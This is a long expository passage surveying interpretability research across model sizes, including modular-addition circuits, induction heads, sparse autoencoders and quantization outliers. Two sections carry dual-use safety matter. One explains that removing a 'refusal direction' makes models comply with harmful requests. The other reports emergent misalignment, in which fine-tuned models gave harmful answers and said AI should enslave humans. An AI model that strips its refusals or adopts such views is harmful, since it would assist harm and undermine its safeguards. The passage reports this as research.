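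Several measurements suggested that the network used this algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues broke down the network's representation of the 113 numbers into waves, only 6 of 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used 5 of those 6. Of the 512 units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency each. The parameters that turn the units' activations into scores were almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

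Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so the researchers also intervened in the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten patterns from the units' activations and left the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The formula therefore accounts for almost everything the network gets right, and most of what the formula leaves out is noise that raises the loss.

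Because Nanda and colleagues knew the formula, they could track how it developed during training. The rotation circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the answers the network had memorized. The sudden improvement thus followed a gradual change inside the network, but the researchers had no way to predict when accuracy would jump.

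### A second algorithm for the same sums

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths, amounts of training data and prime limits. However, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that fairly small changes to the network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained networks on sums that wrapped around at 59. The rotation method, which they called Clock, requires the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention makes easy. When they kept attention the same for every input, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a method they called Pizza.

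A network that uses Pizza averages the two points on the circle, which gives their midpoint. On a clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1, and both midpoints lie on the line through the centre and the point halfway between 12 and 1. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, on one side of the centre or the other, and each possible answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which is like finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. This takes absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, instead of multiplication.

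The two methods give slightly different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them using one circle, even though their sums differ. It compensates by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

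This factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. When they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. They also measured how the scores responded to small shifts in each number's position. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the two responses should match. The responses were 99 per cent similar in this network but only 33 per cent similar in one with normal attention. A wrong explanation can fit a network's behaviour quite well, as the Clock formula did here.

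Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, in networks from 32 to 512 activations wide. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Two networks trained on the same sums with the same attention setting can therefore use different algorithms just because one is wider. This scale effect doesn't show up in their accuracy, because both networks get every answer right.

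Many networks used neither algorithm in its usual form. Across all the attention settings, 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had the circular representations that Clock and Pizza need. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. These shares may understate how common circles are in normal networks, because the test for a circle was strict and non-circular solutions appeared at low attention settings that ordinary transformers don't have. But Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the other solutions for later, so they could not say how most of their deeper networks add, even though the task is much studied.

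### Whether networks converge on one solution

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits. If this were always true, researchers could study a small network and expect to find its circuits in a large one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the hypothesis on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In each task, the network has to combine two operations from a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a polygon or two ways of reordering five objects.

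They proposed one algorithm for the whole family. The network represents each operation by a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as carrying out the two operations in turn. To score a possible answer c, it combines a and b, undoes c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix:

score = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr is the sum along the diagonal. The score is highest when undoing c after a and b returns everything to where it started. With the simplest matrices for reordering five objects, the score is the number of objects that end up in their original places. The right answer scores 5 and any other answer scores at most 3, because a reordering can't move just one object. For rotations, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is Nanda's formula apart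 from the factor of 2.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of these sets explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, and removing the other 15 per cent did not increase the loss. They found the same general algorithm in other networks they trained with different designs and random starts, but the networks differed in which sets they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not specific circuits (strong universality), so studying one network is not enough to understand the rest.

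Zhong's results suggest that even the weak version needs qualifying, because Pizza doesn't produce the scores that the general formula predicts. The 85 per cent fit doesn't rule out a rival explanation by itself, since the Clock formula reached 75 per cent on a Pizza network. Chughtai and colleagues had better evidence from the activations, which contained the predicted matrices, and from tests that removed parts of the network.

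Later studies have found both similarities and differences between networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that networks that read their inputs one at a time also add with a small number of waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. It looks for universality in a more abstract description of the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves arise by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on parts of a network that happen to start with favourable random values. These random starting values may be one reason why networks trained in the same way end up with different frequencies.

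A circuit found in a toy network gives researchers something to look for in frontier models. A language model that adds correctly might use the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm, memorized sums or a mixture, and researchers have to examine that model to find out.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) asked whether transformers can do Bayesian inference, which means correctly updating the probability of each possible explanation as evidence arrives. A language model's predictions sometimes look Bayesian, but nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed toy tasks in which a formula gives the correct probabilities and there are too many cases to memorize. They called these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", borrowing the term from aeronautical engineering.

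In one task, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and each output belongs to exactly one input. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction gives every unused output the same probability and every used one a probability of zero. Agarwal and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty in bits:

H = log₂(number of unused outputs)

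Uncertainty about the answer starts at 4.32 bits with 20 possible outputs, and falls to 3 bits with 8 left and 1 bit with 2 left. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and each training example used a new one, so the network had to work out the answer from the pairs in that example.

A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. Two sets of predictions can be equally uncertain and still favour different answers, so the researchers also compared the probabilities themselves. For new inputs, the network assigned about 2.7 per cent of the probability to the wrong outputs. This is very close to the correct answer, but not quite the "exact" inference the paper claims.

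In another task, a hidden process moved at random between five states, and the network had to track its state from the symbols the process produced. Over 20 steps, the length used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. Over 50 steps it was 0.029 bits, almost 400 times as large but still small. Because the error grew smoothly, with no jump after step 20, Agarwal and colleagues inferred that the network had learned a rule it could apply at any step. This inference was supported by a test with attention switched off in the top two layers, in which the network still did well over 20 steps but had an error of 1.79 bits over 50.

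They also compared transformers with LSTMs, Mamba and plain feedforward networks. An LSTM reads its input in order and keeps a running summary. Mamba, a newer design, also keeps a summary but controls what enters it based on the content. A plain feedforward network has neither a summary nor attention. Another task tested whether each network, given one item from a list of pairs, could recall its partner.

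| Design | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden process, error in bits | Recall, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

The large gaps in the table are probably real, but the small ones may not be. The transformer in the comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden process, about 650 times the error of the transformer tuned for this task, although both had about 2.7 million parameters. Mamba's lead on this task could therefore depend on the settings.

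Agarwal and colleagues extended their claims to much larger models, arguing that transformers dominate reasoning tasks because they can gather evidence, follow a changing situation and retrieve stored items by content, and not because of scale alone. They also called their tasks a foundation for connecting small, verifiable systems with the reasoning of large language models. But the networks in these experiments were far smaller than GPT-2 small and were not trained on ordinary text. The researchers limited their claim of exact inference to tasks in which evidence can be processed step by step. They excluded general model selection, in which a network must weigh different kinds of explanation. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) has since examined that case.

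The results show that a transformer can learn to do this kind of inference, but not that a network trained on natural text does so. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately made memorization useless, whereas a language model can lower its loss with remembered phrases, rough rules of thumb and many other shortcuts. Ordinary text also lacks the formula that made the test so precise, so researchers can't repeat it on a chatbot's everyday predictions. They can give a large language model the same artificial tasks, but good answers wouldn't show which internal computation produced them, just as they didn't with Clock and Pizza.

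## Looking for the same mechanisms in larger networks

Zhong's experiments on modular addition showed that a wider network may solve a task in a different way with no change in accuracy. Researchers therefore have to look inside a large network to find out whether it has the same mechanism as a small one. They can check whether similar activations appear there, which takes fairly little compute. They can also switch parts off and see what the network can no longer do, which gives better evidence but takes more compute as networks grow.

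### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Professor Okonkwo" and "Professor" appears again, "Okonkwo" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head is an attention head that predicts words in this way. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. At the second "Professor", the induction head attends to the token whose record is "Professor", which is "Okonkwo", and raises the probability that "Okonkwo" comes next. This works even for pairs of words that never occurred together in training.

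Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, first worked out this circuit in two-layer networks that had attention heads but no MLPs, the blocks of units that follow the attention heads in each layer of an ordinary language model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked whether induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning in networks of every size. By in-context learning they meant that a network predicts better when it has more text to go on, which they measured as

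loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

The study followed 34 networks through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In networks with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. Ordinary one-layer networks, which have no earlier layer to supply the records, never developed much in-context learning.

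Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that one layer would be enough. In the new design, each head compared the current token's query with a mixture of two keys:

new key = s × (the token's own key) + (1 − s) × (the previous token's key)

Training determined the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. One-layer networks of this kind did develop in-context learning, and two-layer networks developed it earlier than usual.

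They also switched off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small networks without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Small networks with MLPs also got worse at in-context learning without these heads, but there the heads and the MLPs may work together, so the size of the drop is not a clean measure of the heads' contribution.

The researchers had no such tests for the largest networks. They had only about 15 snapshots of each network's training, so the simultaneous appearance of induction heads and in-context learning was weaker evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter network, they found one induction head that also translated between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit.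 It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25 per cent if its attention had been spread evenly. These few examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but they can't show how much of a large network's in-context learning depends on those heads.

Olsson and colleagues graded their best evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
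|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that the mechanism stays the same in large networks, mainly because the measurements looked alike at every size and this was the simplest explanation. Two of the paper's own observations weaken that argument. First, loss fell by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and 500th token in tiny and large networks alike, although the large ones had already gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Taking another 0.4 nats off a lower loss is probably harder and may need other mechanisms. Second, there were signs that GPT-2 builds induction heads differently. The earlier head passes on the position of the previous occurrence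 of the current token, and the induction head looks one place further along. The paper defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, so its definition covers both versions. It also warns that larger networks have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time, and that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude calls for caution.

#### Heads that represent the task

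In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; early," it should continue with "late". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested what causes this in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were from Pythia, EleutherAI's series of openly available models in many sizes.

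They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and inserted the recorded average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score. The two groups hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores. But heads in each group usually ranked above 90 per cent of all heads on the other group's score, so an experimenter who removes the top induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads.

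Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each group of heads while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing randomly chosen heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two groups' effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally. A researcher who had studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in the others.

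Yin and Steinhardt thought that most of their disagreement with earlier work came from the choice of measure, although it looks like a scale effect. On Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, by a margin that shrank with size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, neither group mattered more than random heads on that measure. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson's results for small networks, though the two teams removed heads in different ways and from different kinds of network. Bairstow had warned against mistaking other differences for scale effects in wind tunnel tests.

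A later comparison, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), supports the distinction between the measures. Removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did in all three models tested, while removing induction heads did more harm to the token-loss measure. Two of the models, one that gained layers during training and one that used the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, so a network's design also affects how much it relies on them.

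Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the other direction. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the network learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already suggested that induction heads were only part of the explanation. It reports that in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, several heads with a strong effect on few-shot tasks paid attention to the example answers, as an induction head might, but did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

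Induction heads remain important for tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that a model had to learn to predict from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance, which might mean that it had another mechanism for the task, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. MLPs can matter as much as the heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, switching off the best induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, and switching off the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

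Theory has so far covered only very simple cases, not the 13-billion-parameter network. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can move its parameters in only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time.

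### Addition in language models

Nanda's toy network did modular addition by placing numbers on circles and rotating them, which gave researchers a precise mechanism to look for in larger networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. These models had learned from general text and were tested on ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, their accuracy was 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent respectively.

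Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for a number a closely followed a combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is a straight line, and each pair after it is a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a coiled spring. These periods suit decimal numbers, unlike the toy network's frequencies, which had no obvious meaning. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with T = 10 gives the last digit.

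On the circle with T = 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees and add up to 342, the position of 95. The straight line can then distinguish 95 from 195.

A good fit could be a coincidence, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, replaced the model's activations for the new number with the helix for the original one, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the full original activations, compared with 74 per cent for the best general-purpose summary with nine numbers and 37 per cent for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had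 no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did roughly as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

They also traced most of the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. With only 1 per cent of the units in the MLPs active and the rest fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts.

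Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs turn two helices into one, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock algorithm from Pizza. They suspected that the MLPs use Clock's trigonometric rules, but Pizza also produces a representation of the sum, so a helix for the answer does not show which algorithm the model uses. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLPs are different. For tasks such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix accounted for less of the effect than it did for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark accepted that Clock might be one of several methods working together, and that models of other sizes might add differently. Others had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb held in particular units.

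#### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while the other uses the 6 and the 9 to find that it ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit picks out one of them. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so they could not have relied on its explanation instead of examining its internal computation.

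The last-digit path carries the same information as a circle with T = 10, and the estimate resembles the line and the largest circle. The two studies are therefore compatible, although they used different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to the activations. *Circuit Tracing* describes Anthropic's method, which replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation whose features are easier to interpret, then traces how those features affect one another and the answer. Because the replacement model is only approximate, researchers have to confirm their findings by changing activations in the original model. The agreement between the studies makes it likely that models of quite different sizes break addition into similar parts, but the models may combine those parts differently.

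### Circuits across sizes

Researchers can compare a whole circuit across two networks by checking whether both contain attention heads that do the same jobs. The usual test case is a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, some heads detect that Tom's name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a third group, called name movers, copies the remaining name into the answer.

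In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for this and other simple tasks through training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of component appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. This is some of the better evidence that circuits carry over between sizes, because they compared the same tasks in models built and trained alike. But the largest model was only 40 times the size of the smallest, and much smaller than frontier models even in 2024. The tasks also had to be easy enough for small models, so the study could not cover abilities that only large models have.

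How similar two circuits look also depends on how finely one examines them. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split each head and MLP into independent directions and measured which ones a task needs. They found that a single head, such as a name mover, carries out several overlapping functions along different directions. A head in a large model could therefore do the same job as one in GPT-2 small, plus others that a comparison of whole heads would miss.

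#### A 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues tested circuit analysis on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla from Hoffmann's work on scaling laws. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from the correct answer to the letter beside it.

The standard methods still worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations, measured each component's effect on the answer, and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that mattered. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and raised its probability.

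Explaining these heads correctly was harder than finding them. With the usual labels A, B, C and D, the heads seemed to use something like a letter's place in the list, and the researchers could greatly simplify the heads' calculations without losing performance. When the labels were random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did, a problem that a test with only the usual labels would not have revealed.

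### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate features stored in superposition. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which most values are 0, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x′ = Cf + d

Training adjusts the tables A and C and the lists b and d to reduce

Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which texts make each value in f large.

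In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 units. They focused on a version with 4,096 features, many of which responded to something recognizable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The network's individual units were usually much harder to interpret.

About eight months later the company reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Adly Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It also affected the model's output. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even wrote that it was the bridge.

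The method had carried over from a one-layer network to a large model, but it missed much of the model's knowledge. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but only about 60 per cent of them had corresponding features among the 34 million the researchers extracted. The researchers could not count all the missing features, which they could have done in a toy network.

#### Doubts about their usefulness

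In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including types of request that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, did this almost perfectly. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new types. The team decided to make sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

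This failure shows that recognizable features in a small network were weak evidence that sparse autoencoders would be useful in practice. It does not show that the method stops working as models grow, because Bricken's team had never tried a comparable task on the one-layer network. Features that people can name may be a poor basis for detecting harmful requests in a model of any size.

Opinion on sparse autoencoders was still divided in 2026. Naseem credits them with separating mixed features, but lists difficulties with scaling and a trade-off between simple features and accurate reconstruction. Madsen and colleagues object that a feature can help to rebuild an activation without being a real part of the computation. They had an interest in the comparison, since they were presenting their own alternative. But the objection is sound, because sparse autoencoders are trained to reproduce activations,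 not to find the causes of the model's output. Anthropic's circuit tracing partly addresses this by training its features to imitate what the MLPs compute.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

If two models represent a property in corresponding ways, researchers should be able to find it in one and use it in the other. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 chat models from five families, ranging in size from Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion parameters) to Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion). They transferred tools in both directions between every two models, for a total of 110 ordered pairs.

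One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and for harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The other tools used directions to identify correct answers to questions and positive film reviews.

To carry a direction across, Armstrong and colleagues gave both models the same prompts and fitted a linear map, which predicts each activation in the target model as a weighted sum of those in the source model. They then applied the map to the source model's tool and measured

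recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of the target's own tool − effect of no tool)

Suppose a model never refuses harmless requests by itself, refuses 90 per cent of them with its own refusal direction, and refuses 50 per cent with a carried one. The recovery is then 56 per cent.

The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map. ARC and TruthfulQA are two sets of multiple-choice questions.

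| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The first three columns of figures give the recovery, and the last gives accuracy, which was 89.5 per cent with the target model's own tool. Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent of the refusal effect, so arbitrary disturbance of the model did not cause the success. The extra prompts did not need labels, and 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were usually enough for refusal.

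Size made little difference once the map had suitable prompts. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101 per cent of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, a model 70 times as large, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 per cent. This is unusually direct evidence that small and large models correspond, because the transferred direction changed the large model's behaviour.

#### When the transfer failed

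A linear map can't carry a direction along which the prompts used to fit it never varied. School mathematics problems contain hardly anything to refuse, so a map fitted to them carried almost none of the refusal direction. The ARC result is more surprising, because the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. But the correctness tool takes a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted only to questions.

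Armstrong and colleagues expressed this as a coverage score c, between 0 and 1, for how much of a tool lies in directions that the prompts cover. If the two models correspond linearly on those prompts, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, c was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. In the best case, κ = 1, the angle could be up to 28 degrees with the first map but only 6 with the second. In practice, refusal directions with a score of 0.95 or more recovered 99 per cent of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

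Armstrong and colleagues also fitted maps to one subject and tested them on another. In 90 per cent of the combinations, the map's predictions were worse than guessing the average. A map that covered all nine subjects worked on all of them. Like a turbulence factor measured with a sphere, a map can mislead when someone applies it to cases unlike those used to derive it.

Some targets had no effect to recover. Mistral-7B refused only 9 per cent of harmful requests to begin with, so Armstrong and colleagues left it out as a target for refusal. On ARC, the correctness direction helped the two smallest models too little to leave an effect to recover. Llama-3.2-1B scored 37 per cent without it and 34 with it, whereas Qwen2.5-72B rose from 58 to 93. A researcher who had tried the correctness direction only on the smallest model's ARC answers would have dismissed it. The right layer can also differ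 between models. In most of them the refusal direction worked halfway through the model, but in Qwen2.5-72B it had no effect there and worked three-quarters of the way through.

These results do not let anyone predict a large model from a small one alone, because fitting the map requires the large model's activations. For refusal, the transfer does not save work, because the researchers could use the same 32 prompts to build a direction inside the target that recovered 97 per cent of the effect. The transfer saved labels only with the other tools. The researchers also tested only single directions, not circuits or features from sparse autoencoders. Outsiders cannot get the activations they would need from most frontier models.

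### From large models back to small ones

Researchers found emergent misalignment in large models first. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect also occurred in an open model with 32 billion parameters, but less often, and that model's answers were frequently incoherent.

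In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues looked for a version of the effect that was easier to study. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. With this data, the effect appeared in three model families and in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and up to 99 per cent of the answers were coherent. They also produced it with a very small addition to the parameters of a single layer, which makes the change much easier to trace.

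Like Wortsman's small networks that failed in training, these models let researchers with modest computers study a problem first seen in large ones. The small models can be useful without resembling GPT-4o in every respect, but any explanation found in them still has to be tested in larger models.

Armstrong and colleagues recount that A. R. Syed (2026) tried to transfer the internal cause of emergent misalignment between models by mapping a direction linked to it across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much, so the result was inconclusive.

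## Properties that appear or reverse as networks grow

Many circuits and directions carry over from small networks to larger ones, but large networks also have some properties that a person who had studied only small ones would not expect. The best way to find such properties is to study a size series, a set of networks built and trained alike except for size. Researchers often have to use networks from different developers instead, which makes it hard to tell which differences are due to size and which to training methods.

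### Outlier activations

The best-documented case came from an attempt to save memory. Developers usually store each parameter and activation in 16 bits. Quantization rounds these numbers to 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, which halves the memory. The simplest method scales a whole table of numbers by its largest value:

stored integer = round(127 × value / largest absolute value)

Suppose the largest activation is 3. The integers then stand for values 0.024 apart, and an activation of 0.2 becomes 8, which stands for 0.19. If one activation is 60 instead, the values are 0.47 apart and 0.2 becomes 0, so a single extreme activation can cause most of the small ones to be rounded to 0.

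Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, tried this on five language models from Meta and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A network with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Parameters | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before rounding | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
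| After simple 8-bit rounding | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Increase | 242% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 53% |
| With outliers kept at 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Rounding raised the largest model's perplexity by 53 per cent, which made the model worse than one a tenth of its size. A researcher who had tested only the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters would have expected a rise of about 5 per cent. The smallest model's perplexity also rose sharply, but apparently for a different reason. A finer method of rounding brought it back to 25.72, but left the largest model's perplexity 8 per cent above its original value.

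In the large models, a few dimensions had activations up to 20 times as large as the rest. Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its activations reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 per cent of the layers and at 6 per cent of the token positions. They chose the two percentages so that the smallest model had exactly one outlier. Across ten models, the share of layers affected by outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35 to 75 per cent. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions.

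Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, whereas setting seven random dimensions to zero raised it by 0.1 per cent. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and rounded the other 99.9 per cent of the values, which removed almost all the damage from rounding.

The change looks sudden when plotted against the number of parameters, but gradual when plotted against perplexity. The number of outliers increased with every improvement in perplexity, though not with every increase in size. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size is only one of several causes, and that the trend in smaller models might give advance warning of the change.

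The choice of models gives another reason to doubt a sharp threshold. The steepest part of the curve lies between the only model with 6 billion parameters, EleutherAI's GPT-J, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, which differ in developer as well as size. Meta's next smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, or gradually.

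### The effect of training choices

Simple 8-bit rounding makes Meta's OPT-175B perform much worse but only slightly affects BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size. This resembles the dispute between the Paris and Göttingen laboratories, which measured different drag on spheres at the same Reynolds number.

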